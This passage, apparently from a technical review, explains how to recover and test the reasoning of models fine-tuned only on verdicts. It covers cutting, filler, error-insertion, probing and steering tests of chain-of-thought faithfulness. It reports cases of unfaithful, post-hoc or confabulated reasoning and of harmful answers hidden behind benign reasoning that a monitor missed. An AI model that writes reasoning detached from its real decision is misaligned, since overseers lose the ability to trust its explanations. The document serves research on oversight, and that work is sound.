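Mendi and Bent made two passes over their training examples, so any set larger than 320 would have meant more than 20 updates.

The number of updates exaggerates the difference between the studies. With the kind of optimiser that all three used, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough idea of how far the weights can move. That product is 0.006 for Sheikh and about 0.01 for Twist and colleagues, allowing for the rise and fall of their learning rate during training. Twist and colleagues made a hundred times as many updates as Sheikh, but may have moved the weights less than twice as far.

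Even this product doesn't reliably predict damage. When Sheikh trained the drilled model on instructions for 60 updates at a third of the stress test's learning rate, the product was the same as in the stress test, but the extra loss was 13.1 points instead of 36.2.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning can survive longer training. Twist and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check 100 of Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning blocks on grade-school mathematics from before the chemistry training and 100 from after it. It rated 94% correct before and 92% after. But these blocks came only from problems on which the model still reasoned. Their Llama model fared worse, losing accuracy even where it still produced reasoning blocks.

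Sheikh also extended his answer-only training on the arithmetic search task, and the results varied greatly. One model, trained by reinforcement learning and never drilled, started with a forced accuracy of 62.2%. After 80 updates, this had fallen to 21.4% in one run and 53.9% in another. The tests allowed only 4,096 tokens, so some of the loss may come from searches that were cut off. Longer training on bare answers can therefore weaken forced reasoning even without drilling, but Sheikh does not report briefly retraining these models to see whether they still had the ability.

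Another difference is that Sheikh trained on puzzles and tested on mathematics. A company usually tests a verdict model on the task it was trained for, where the damage tends to be greatest. Mendi and Bent tried prompting and prefilling on the task they had trained their classifier for, without success. That failure does not show that the training had erased the reasoning, because Sheikh's drilled model also did badly with its reasoning block open and then recovered within five retraining updates. Mendi and Bent report no brief retraining of their classifier, so it is still unknown whether its reasoning was erased.

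Retraining a verdict model also has to preserve what it learned from the verdicts. Sheikh measured how much mathematical ability the model recovered, but not how much of its puzzle or instruction training survived. If the shop retrained its model on the untuned model's reasoning about refund cases, it could also bring back the untuned model's verdicts. If it instead asked for explanations that fit its recorded decisions, it would be training on answer-conditioned rationales.

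The format-only examples avoid both problems because they have nothing to do with refunds. The shop could collect 160 to 640 of them from the untuned model, train the fine-tuned model on them for 5 to 20 updates, and measure free, forced and direct accuracy on refund cases before and after. Nobody appears to have published this experiment on a model fine-tuned only on verdicts.

All three studies trained adapters and left the original weights fixed. Sheikh points out that this made some recovery possible in principle, and that relearning might take more training after full fine-tuning, which changes the original weights.

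### Switching the adapter off

An adapter also allows a simpler repair, since switching it off restores the original model and its reasoning. An operator who has merged the adapter into the weights or fine-tuned all the weights can load a saved copy of the original instead.

But that reasoning belongs to the original model, which may reach a different verdict. In Mendi and Bent's test of when to speak up, the fine-tuned model answering directly caught 35 of about 38 opportunities, while the original model with reasoning caught 16. So in at least 19 of those 35 cases, the original model reasoned and then decided to stay silent. The error rates imply that the two models disagreed on between 35 and 209 of the 400 cases overall. A reviewer who read the original model's reasoning beside the fine-tuned model's verdict would often be reading an argument for the opposite decision.

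Even when the verdicts agree, the original model's reasoning is only an argument for the decision, not a record of how the fine-tuned model reached it. The shop could still run both models and send every disagreement to a person, but each case would then need a second, slower response.

It could also copy the original model's reasoning into the fine-tuned model's block as a long prefill and let the fine-tuned model give the verdict. That verdict might still not depend on the day count.

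## Testing the recovered reasoning by cutting, replacing and corrupting it

If a verdict depends on the reasoning written before it, editing that reasoning should sometimes change the verdict. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short, replacing it with dots, adding a mistake to it or rewording it, and then asking for the answer again. Li and Debnath also checked for reasoning that only repeats the answer. Most of these tests require the model to continue from an edited reasoning block, so anyone who can prefill a response can run them.

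### One verdict under four tests

Suppose the shop has got its model to reason again about the headphones bought on 3 March and returned on 4 April. The reasoning block now reads:

> The customer bought the headphones on 3 March and returned them on 4 April. That is 32 days. The limit is 30 days, so the return is too late.

The model then gives its verdict, "refuse". To find out whether the verdict came from the day count or from the model's tendency to refuse headphones, the shop first replays the block unedited a few times. If the verdict sometimes changes, the shop has to subtract that noise from every later result.

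The shop cuts the reasoning by keeping only the first sentence, closing the block and letting the model give a verdict. It repeats this with the first two sentences, and with none. If the model still refuses when it has only the dates, the refusal didn't depend on the written count. The model may have counted the days without writing anything down, or refused because of the headphones.

For the filler test, the shop replaces the whole block of reasoning with dots or neutral text of the same length. A model performs another round of computation for every token, so filler of equal length removes the content but preserves the extra computation before the verdict. If the verdict changes, either it depended on the content or the strange text disrupted the model.

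To insert an error, the shop changes "32 days" to "22 days", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. A model that uses the count will write that 22 days is within the limit and grant the refund. If it writes this and still refuses, the verdict did not depend on the reasoning. The error has to move the count across the limit, since changing 32 to 35 should not change the verdict.

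The repetition check requires no new response. The shop removes the verdict and its obvious variants from the block and looks at what remains, which here is the dates, the count and the limit. Nothing would remain of a block that contained only "This should be refused".

| Test | What the block contains | Verdict if the model relies on the count | Verdict if it relies on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
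| Cut | the two dates | uncertain | refuse |
| Filler | dots | uncertain | refuse |
| Error | "That is 22 days", then the model's own continuation | refund | refuse |
| Repetition | the original text | contains a count | may also contain a count |

Only the error test clearly separates the two explanations here. Without the count, even a model that normally relies on it may default to refusing headphones, which leaves its verdict unchanged.

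Cutting the reasoning or replacing it with filler is more informative when the reasoning has to override that habit. If the headphones came back after 12 days, a model that relies on the day count grants the refund with its full reasoning but may refuse it once the count is removed. The shop can find such cases by first collecting the model's direct answers, then picking the cases where they differ from its verdicts with reasoning.

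### The original experiments

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and cut each sample after every sentence. Let *m*(*f*) be the share of answers that stay the same when the model has only the first fraction *f* of its reasoning. Their score is the area above this curve:

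∫₀¹ (1 − *m*(*f*)) d*f*

A score of 0 means that no cut changed any answer.

They inserted mistakes by having another model rewrite one sentence with a plausible error, then let the assistant continue from there. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The other model changed 24% to 20%. The assistant then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, found that 6% was not an option and chose 4.67%. They scored this test in the same way, with *f* as the fraction of the reasoning before the mistake. The table shows four of the eight sets.

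| Questions | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet cutting it changed more answers there than on any other dataset except AQuA. Reasoning can therefore influence answers without improving them, so comparing accuracy with and without reasoning cannot replace these tests.

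On ARC Easy, the assistant was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so reasoning had little chance to change its answers. Two other results suggest that reasoning matters less when a task is easy for the model. On addition problems, reasoning changed fewer of a model's answers when the sums were easier. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the larger model. An unchanged verdict may therefore mean only that the case was easy for the model.

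Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy on any set, whatever the number of dots, so extra computation alone does not explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the reasoning changed accuracy little, which counts against the idea that the model hid useful information in its choice of words.

Lanham and colleagues could not independently check how the model reached its answers, and they use each test to rule out one kind of failure. An explanation could pass every test and still be incomplete. The shop's model might refuse only when the count is above 30 and the product is a pair of headphones, but write down only the count. Changing the count from 32 to 22 would flip the verdict, but a reviewer would still not learn that the product mattered.

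### Reasoning prompted from models trained on bare answers

Lobo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on recovered reasoning, because they trained models on answers alone and then prompted them for numbered steps. They kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and either stopped there, added filler or reworded the rest. They then measured how often the model's answer matched the one it gave with its original reasoning. For cutting and filler, a higher match rate means the answer depended less on the removed steps.

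After training on medical exam answers (MedQA) or common-sense answers (CosmosQA), Llama-3-8B-Instruct generally had higher match rates in both the cutting and filler tests, meaning its answers depended less on its written reasoning. Lobo and colleagues show these results as curves and do not state the size of the increase. They repeated the tests with three adapter sizes, and at every size the reasoning became less faithful on MedQA, CosmosQA and a second medical test. They do not make this claim for grade-school mathematics.

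Fine-tuning had minimal effect on the faithfulness of GPT-4's reasoning, and GPT-3.5 behaved similarly. Lobo and colleagues attribute the GPT-4 result to the model's size, as they did its small loss of accuracy. GPT-4 also had less faithfulness to lose, since many of its steps seem to have had little influence on its answers before fine-tuning, when its match rates stayed fairly stable however early they cut its reasoning.

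One of their sample prompts shows how the tests work on a real case. A 16-year-old girl has fallen on her outstretched hand, her wrist is tender near the thumb, and her X-rays look normal. The original reasoning, from a version of GPT-3.5 trained on MedQA, has four steps:

1. It repeats the findings.
2. It suspects a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist.
3. It explains that an early X-ray can miss such a fracture.
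4. It recommends a thumb cast and new X-rays in two weeks.

The model still chose the cast and the new X-rays when it had only the first step, and when filler replaced the other three steps. So it didn't need the diagnosis in the written reasoning to reach its answer. But this is a textbook case, and a model that knows it well can go straight from the findings to the treatment. The sample doesn't show whether the model would need its reasoning for a less familiar injury.

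The rewording test has a flaw in this sample. Lobo and colleagues reworded the last three steps, but the reworded fourth step still recommends a thumb cast and X-rays in two weeks, so the model could copy the treatment from there. Lanham and colleagues had noticed that the answer almost always appears near the end of the reasoning, so they reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest.

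The higher match rates for the fine-tuned Llama could have several causes. Its reasoning was sometimes so repetitive that cutting it removed no information. For the contact lens wearer described earlier, the last seven of the ten steps added nothing new, so the answer would probably stay the same without them even if the model used everything it wrote. Training on MedQA also improved the model's direct answers to medical questions, so it may have needed its reasoning less. It may also have written useful steps but failed to use them.

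For a reviewer, all three causes mean that the steps after the cut did not determine the answer. But the right repair depends on the cause. Repetitive reasoning needs better content, while good reasoning that the model ignores needs more influence on the verdict.

### Separating the content from the format

Cutting the reasoning removes content and also leaves the model with an abnormally short reasoning block. Mendi and Bent tried to separate these effects in the untuned Qwen3-8B, using their task of deciding whether an assistant should speak up. They compared the model's decisions after its full reasoning with its decisions after half of that reasoning and after neutral filler of matching length.

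Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the decisions, and replacing it with filler changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which this model also chooses almost every time it answers without reasoning. Disturbing the reasoning seems to make the model revert to speaking regardless of the reasoning's content, so the 27.7% is weak evidence that those decisions depended on the missing half.

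Mendi and Bent estimate the effect of the content as the difference between the two rates:

40.3% − 27.7% = 12.6 percentage points

Keeping the first half of the real reasoning left more decisions unchanged than using filler did. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in ten million (p = 7.0 × 10⁻⁸). They conclude that the reasoning had a modest but real influence on the decisions.

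The estimate depends on what the filler replaced. The paper describes it in one place as replacing the removed reasoning and in another as replacing the entire block. If the filler replaced the entire block, the 12.6 points measure what the first half contributed. If the first half stayed and the filler followed it, they measure how much harm the filler did. The conclusion about content holds only if the filler replaced the entire block.

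Filler can also disrupt the model more than a short block does, which would make the content look more influential than it is. Researchers disagree about the best kind of filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces all of the reasoning with three dots, citing earlier evidence that filler gives more reliable measurements when it does not repeat. This avoids a long, unnatural string but does not control for length. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reasoning with the same number of tokens of reasoning about an unrelated puzzle, and also instructs the model to write such reasoning. The result resembles an ordinary reasoning block but contains nothing useful for the case. An operator could run two kinds of filler and trust the result more if they agree.

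The direction of the changes also matters. If a model defaults to speaking when its reasoning is disturbed, its output can change only in the cases where it originally stayed silent, so its decisions to speak look independent of the reasoning even if they are not. The shop would have the same problem if a disturbed block pushed its model towards refusal, because refusals would then hardly ever change. It should therefore count changed refunds and changed refusals separately.

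Mendi and Bent found that the content effect varied a good deal between training runs. They trained the reasoning model further with three random seeds, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct decisions. The difference between filler and cutting was 4.6 points in one run, −7.0 in another and 11.0 in the third. Someone who briefly retrains a model and compares its score with the original would need several runs to tell a real change from this variation.

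They also tried to train the model to depend on its reasoning, with a bonus whenever cutting the reasoning changed a correct decision. The differences in those three runs were 6.3 to 11.0 points, all below the untuned model's 12.6. Their explanation is that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a reasoning block, whatever it contains. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the cutting test to choose the most faithful examples for prompts and for fine-tuning. Faithfulness improved only marginally, and the gains did not carry over to other kinds of question.

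Mendi and Bent report this filler control only for the untuned and reinforcement-trained models. They give no such figures for the classifier they trained on bare decisions, so the 12.6 points don't indicate what prompting could restore in it.

### The same weights on banking queries and mathematics

Li and Debnath ran all four tests in an earlier version of their study, which covered only the Qwen and Gemma models and used competition mathematics instead of GSM8K. Their verdict-only models wrote no reasoning to corrupt, and the researchers did not try to restore it by prompting. The results therefore cover only untuned models and models trained with methods meant to preserve reasoning.

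For the error test, the researchers introduced an error into a decisive step of the model's own reasoning, let the model continue from there, and counted how often its answer followed the error. The table includes models trained on reasoning written by larger "teacher" models, and a Qwen model trained on bare labels with the empty reasoning block left out of the loss.

| Model | Task | Answers that followed the error | Change in accuracy (points) |
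|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untuned | banking | 1.0% | 0.0 |
| | mathematics | 45.0% | −33.0 |
| Qwen, teachers' reasoning | banking | 16.0% | −12.7 |
| | mathematics | 16.9% | −6.5 |
| Qwen, empty block left out of the loss | banking | 30.7% | −16.7 |
| Gemma, untuned | banking | 1.3% | 0.0 |
| | mathematics | 54.3% | −15.7 |
| Gemma, teachers' reasoning | banking | 22.5% | −19.9 |
| | mathematics | 33.3% | −2.6 |

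The gap in faithfulness between the two tasks is as wide for the untuned Gemma as for the untuned Qwen model mentioned earlier. Each model had the same weights on both tasks, so faithfulness measured on one task doesn't show how faithful a model will be on another. A shop that tests its recovered model on arithmetic puzzles learns little about whether the model's reasoning is faithful when it decides refunds.

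Training on the teachers' reasoning made the model's banking answers follow errors in its reasoning more often. This fits *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which studied analytical and common-sense questions. It found that models trained on another model's reasoning relied heavily on their own reasoning, while ordinary instruction-tuned models and other reasoning models often used theirs only to justify an answer.

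On mathematics, Qwen's teacher-trained version followed errors less often than the untuned model. Li and Debnath take the low rates as a sign that most answers ignored the corrupted step. The model may instead have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which a simple tally also counts as not following. Their other results favour this second explanation for mathematics. Removing the reasoning altogether lowered this Qwen model's score by 45.9 points, so its answers clearly depended on what it wrote. The shop can tell the two apart by reading the continuation, since a model that writes "22 days, no, 32" has used the corrupted number of days and corrected it.

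The filler test also supports the conclusion that the content of the reasoning matters. The teacher-trained Qwen model scored about 76% on mathematics with its reasoning, 30.3% with none and 24.7% with filler of matching length. The extra computation did not help, and the filler may have slightly hurt performance.

Li and Debnath cut the reasoning at different points and found that the first quarter gave about 95% of the benefit, while the rest added only two or three points of accuracy. They have no explanation for this, but the models may reach an answer early and spend the rest of the block checking it. The position of an edit matters, because an error near the end of a long block may have no effect even when the answer depends heavily on the beginning.

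### When copying looks like dependence

The Qwen model trained with the empty block left out of the loss had the highest rate of following errors on the banking queries, 30.7%. This is weak evidence that it was the best repair on that task, because 99.7% of its reasoning only repeated the answer. One block, for example, contained only "unable_to_verify_identity". As mentioned earlier, the model's valid reasoning rate of 99.4% meant little for the same reason.

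Li and Debnath write that they misread the 30.7% at first. Since the block held only the label, corrupting it meant changing the text that the model was about to copy. The answer did depend on the block, but no reasoning had taken place there. The three measures only make sense together:

| Valid reasoning rate | Share that repeats the answer | Share that follows errors | Likely explanation | Example |
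|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | the model copies its answer from the block | Qwen with the empty block left out of the loss, banking |
| high | low | high | the answer depends on the reasoning | untuned Qwen, mathematics |
| high | low | low | the reasoning is decorative, or the model corrects the errors | untuned Qwen, banking |
| low | any | low | the model reasons too rarely to judge | one attempted repair of Gemma |

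The possibility of corrected errors is an addition to Li and Debnath's own interpretation, which treats the third pattern as decorative.

Copying the verdict from the conclusion in the block is harmless when that conclusion follows from the steps before it. If the shop's model counts 32 days, writes "so the return is too late" and then refuses, the last step may be little more than copying, but the count still determined the verdict. Editing the conclusion is a poor test of whether the count mattered, because changing "too late" to "in time" would probably flip the verdict of almost any model, including one that had written the conclusion first and then produced a count to match.

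The shop can avoid this by deleting the last sentence and changing only the number. The block then ends with "That is 22 days", with no conclusion for the model to copy. If the verdict is still "refund", it must have come from the number. The shop should also try an edit that keeps the meaning, such as replacing "That is 32 days" with "32 days have passed". If this flips the verdict as often as the change to 22 does, the model is reacting to the edit itself, not to the number of days.

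### Verdicts too certain to move

After verdict-only fine-tuning, a model may give its verdict a probability close to 1 in nearly every case. Mendi and Bent found this problem when they scored each reasoning step by how much it raised the probability of the final decision. On their task, the decision token had a probability near 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so the scores were zero both for genuine reasoning and for explanations known to have been written after the decision.

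Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "refuse" from 99.99% to 99.9%. The verdict stays the same and the probability barely changes, but the odds fall from about 10,000 to 1 to about 1,000 to 1. An operator who records log-odds will see this effect, which is easy to miss when looking only at probabilities or changed verdicts.

A score can also err in the opposite direction. Let *p* be the probability of the original verdict after the original reasoning, and *q* its probability after the edit. Liu and colleagues use

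(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

which is 0 when the edit has no effect and approaches 1 when it makes the verdict almost impossible. A fall from 99.99% to 99.9% gives a score of 0.82. So does a fall from 90% to 35%, which would reverse a choice between two verdicts. With near-certain verdicts, this score can make a trivial change look decisive. The number of changed verdicts should therefore stand beside any score of this kind.

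### Tests on a model trained to answer directly

Liu and colleagues warn that removing or replacing reasoning can take a model outside the format it was trained on, and so exaggerate how much it depends on the reasoning. For a verdict-only model, this bias may differ between tests. If its training examples had an empty reasoning block, removing all the reasoning returns it to the format in which it learned its verdicts, so it will probably answer confidently, and often correctly. Replacing the reasoning with filler puts it in a format it has never seen. The training format alone could therefore explain a large effect from filler and almost none from removal.

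Changing a single number leaves the format almost intact, so the error test is probably the fairest for such a model. It also checks whether a different fact in the reasoning would have led to a different decision, which is what a reviewer cares about.

Checking first that a test can detect reasoning known to have no influence is helpful. To do this, Liu and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think to write reasoning for puzzles when the prompt already contained the answer. As training went on, their removal score fell relative to the original model, as it should for reasoning written with the answer already given. This was a fairly easy check, because the prompt still contained the answer when they removed the reasoning. A verdict-only model has no answer in its prompt and has to produce the verdict from its weights.

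The shop could run a harder check with its own model. It would collect the fine-tuned model's direct verdicts, have the untuned model write a justification for each one, and place these justifications, without their concluding sentences, in the fine-tuned model's reasoning block. The justifications cannot have produced the original verdicts because they were written afterward. The shop would then change the day count in both the justifications and the recovered reasoning, and compare how often the verdict changes to match. A model may respond to a changed number in any text placed before its verdict, even text written to justify a decision it had already made. If the two rates are similar, the error test has shown that the model can use a day count in its reasoning block, but not that its own reasoning produced the verdict.

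## Testing whether the verdict was settled before the reasoning began

With an open model, an operator can look for an early verdict in the activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. This can show whether the model had already settled on a verdict when it began to write, which editing a reasoning block doesn't show.

### Reading a verdict from the activations

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To build one, the shop would run its model on a few hundred refund cases, save the activations from one layer at the last token before the reasoning, and record the verdict the model went on to give. It would then fit one weight per activation. If **h** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe computes

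*P*(refuse) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

The shop then tests the probe on cases it did not use to fit it. The probe's AUROC measures how well it ranks refusals above refunds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Accuracy would mislead when one verdict is rare, because a probe that always predicted the common verdict would usually be right.

A high AUROC before the reasoning starts doesn't prove that the model has already decided. The activations also represent the case itself, and the probe may have learned that cases about headphones usually end in refusal. The shop therefore needs a text-only baseline, a second classifier that uses only the text of the case. The probe's AUROC suggests an early decision only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline's.

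Earlier researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to predict labels computed from its own activations, and took its success as a sign of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show that a simple baseline classifier that saw only the input's word embeddings did as well or better.

Comparing the probe with the baseline can also miss verdicts that were settled before the reasoning began. Suppose the shop's model refused refunds on all headphones and refunded everything else. The product would settle every verdict at the start, but the probe could not beat a word count, which would already predict the verdicts perfectly. The comparison is more informative on cases with similar wording but different verdicts.

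### Before and after the reasoning

Mendi and Bent probed two versions of Qwen3-8B. They left reasoning on for the untuned model and turned it off for the one trained on bare decisions to speak or stay silent. Their text baseline used word counts that give rarer words more weight.

| Model | Position of the probe | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, reasoning on | before the reasoning | 0.664 ± 0.034 | 0.631 ± 0.053 |
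| Untuned, reasoning on | after the reasoning | 0.976 ± 0.045 | 0.631 ± 0.053 |
| Verdict-trained, reasoning off | before the verdict | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the untuned model starts reasoning, the probe beats the baseline by only 0.033, which is less than the margin of error on either figure. Mendi and Bent also probed the model a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its reasoning. The AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 at those points and rose only at the end.

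The late rise is weaker evidence than the flat stretch before it, because by the end the model has usually written its conclusion and the probe may just be detecting that. The low early figures are harder to dismiss, though a linear probe could miss a decision that the model represents nonlinearly.

These figures come from 196 three-line cases. Mendi and Bent compared only cases built in the same way, because in a mixed set a probe can learn to tell planted gaps from ordinary conversation. But on full conversations, the early probe modestly beat the text baseline, so with longer inputs the untuned model may lean towards a decision before it reasons.

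A probe could read the verdict-trained model's decision almost perfectly before the model wrote anything. This is expected with reasoning off, since the next token is the verdict. But it still gives reason to doubt any later reasoning, because training has taught the model to reach a verdict without written steps. If the model also does this when the reasoning block is open, it already has a verdict when it starts writing and may produce reasoning to fit it.

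Mendi and Bent did not probe this model with reasoning on, so nobody knows whether the route operates then. Even if the model forms a verdict early, it might later overturn it. The model's error rates imply that switching reasoning on changed at least 132 of its 400 decisions, so the direct verdict often wasn't final. But the change of mode may have caused these differences, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

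An operator could fit two probes at the token that opens the reasoning block, one to predict the model's direct verdict and one to predict its verdict after reasoning. The informative cases are those where the two verdicts differ. If only the direct verdict can be predicted at that token, something during the reasoning overturned it. If the later verdict can already be predicted there, the reasoning probably came too late to affect it. The operator would need to fit both probes in reasoning mode, because Mendi and Bent's probes for short cases performed near chance on full conversations.

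### Steering the answer

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Steering tests whether the model uses it by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, combined the two methods on five instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B).

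The models answered yes-or-no questions in four areas after seeing four worked examples. For each model and task, the researchers recorded the activations just before the reasoning began on 500 training questions. They averaged these separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no", and used the difference between the two averages, **w**, as the probe. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the gain in accuracy, which is an average.

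| Task | Probe AUROC | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Answers changed by replacing reasoning with dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

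On the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped, the answer was easiest to predict before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and the wording of some questions makes the answer obvious, as in one about a soldier at Iwo Jima talking into his iPhone. The high figures may therefore partly reflect an understanding of the sentence, from which the answer follows easily.

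The anachronism results also show that an early answer can still change. The probe predicted it almost perfectly, but misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. A model trained on verdicts might likewise respond to the text in its reasoning block, even if its verdict can be read early.

To steer, the researchers added a multiple of **w** to the activations **x** at every token the model generated:

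**x**′ = **x** + *α***w**

A positive *α* steers the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, the researchers steered equally hard in random directions at right angles to **w**. Steering along **w** changed more answers than random steering for every model and task, most clearly in the two largest models. Strong random steering changed about half of the answers, as guessing would.

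The explanations often changed along with the answers. In one case, Qwen or Gemma was steered towards "yes" on a statement about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw, which it would normally have rejected, and it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. For example, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. A reader can catch this kind of error from the text alone, but has to know the facts to catch a confabulation.

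Many steered explanations were incoherent. In a random sample of 200, GPT-5-mini classed 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 as confabulation, and 40 as having true premises but an unsupported conclusion. It gave the same label on a second pass 81.5% of the time.

The steering continued through the final answer, so it may have directly influenced the words of the answer instead of changing an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a future test in which the steering stops before the answer.

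Cox and colleagues got much weaker results on a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on every task, including anachronisms, where the answer was readable in advance. The researchers suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text they write. They did not test a verdict-trained model, which falls between the two groups because it began as a reasoning model and then learned to answer without reasoning.

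### Checks that need only the model's output

Some signs of a settled verdict appear in ordinary responses. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out before film B and whether film B came out before film A. In each pair, one answer should be "yes" and the other "no".

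When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it also answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one example of this second answer, it did not compare hemispheres and instead wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs of questions, models changed the facts, for instance by giving the same film two release dates.

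Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question, and its mistakes went in that direction. With ten responses per question, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04% (two pairs) with it.

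The bias could be partly read from the models' activations before the reasoning began, which suggests that the reasoning served to support answers that were already more likely. But Arcuschin and colleagues do not rule out the possibility that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls, and that those facts then produce the answer.

The shop can run a similar test by giving its model the same two dates several times with a kettle and several times with headphones. If the model regularly counts 29 days for the kettle and 32 for the headphones, the product is affecting the count, and the written calculation is not independent evidence for the verdict.

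High confidence in the direct verdict is another warning sign. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how confident three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were in their direct answers to multiple-choice questions, then had them reason. In the main analysis, which covers Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, when the model was more confident in its direct answer, its reasoning was shorter and contained more support for one option and less argument against the others, and its final answer more often matched its direct one.

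These are correlations, and easy questions may justify both confidence and brevity. They still suggest caution with a verdict-trained model, which may have near-total confidence in every direct verdict. The shop could sort its cases by that confidence and check whether reasoning ever changes the most confident verdicts, including the wrong ones.

### Reasoning switched back on after training without it

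Training on direct answers can change a model's direct answers while leaving its answers after reasoning largely unchanged. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained adapters for Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with plain answers and no reasoning, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Unlike a typical verdict-trained model, the adapted model still reasoned when he switched reasoning on, so he could test the same weights with and without reasoning.

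One test used 240 new medical questions. Another used 180 wordings of 30 questions to test whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task required. For the second test, the table gives the drop in acceptable answers compared with a model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
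| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Drop on self-interest, reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Drop on self-interest, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

In a separate run at the 75% share, 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning reduced the drop on self-interest from 22.9 points with no reasoning to 4.7, while the same amount of filler reduced it to about 15. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter. Extra tokens alone may also help, though the evidence for that is less certain.

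Kaplan offers several explanations. One is that training on plain answers mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly, so any reasoning phase moves it back towards its older behaviour. Another is that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to affect its answers again.

On either explanation, switching reasoning on is a poor way to investigate a bad verdict that the model gave without reasoning. With reasoning on, the model may give a good verdict and a good argument for it, and the operator then learns nothing about the fault. The shop should first check that the verdict after reasoning matches the one it wants to explain.

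Even when the verdict matches, the reasoning may be misleading. Kaplan describes an experiment by Chua and colleagues (2025), who trained the larger Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice with reasoning off and tested it with reasoning on. The model still gave harmful answers, often after a harmless-sounding justification that a monitoring model did not flag. Chua and colleagues did not test the same model with reasoning off, so their results don't show how much the reasoning suppressed harmful answers.

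When all the training answers were harmful, Kaplan also found 22 responses out of 335 in which acceptable reasoning led to an unacceptable answer, compared with 5 of the reverse. These counts are rough because he had checked his classifier on answers but not on reasoning. A company's records usually reflect one consistent policy, so they resemble the 100% condition more than the mixed ones. A model trained on them may therefore still give the verdicts it learned when reasoning is on, after writing reasoning that doesn't mention what the training taught.

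### Late explanations can be true

A model trained only on choices can sometimes describe what drives them. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The models saw 50 choices per character, answered only "A" or "B", and never saw the weights.

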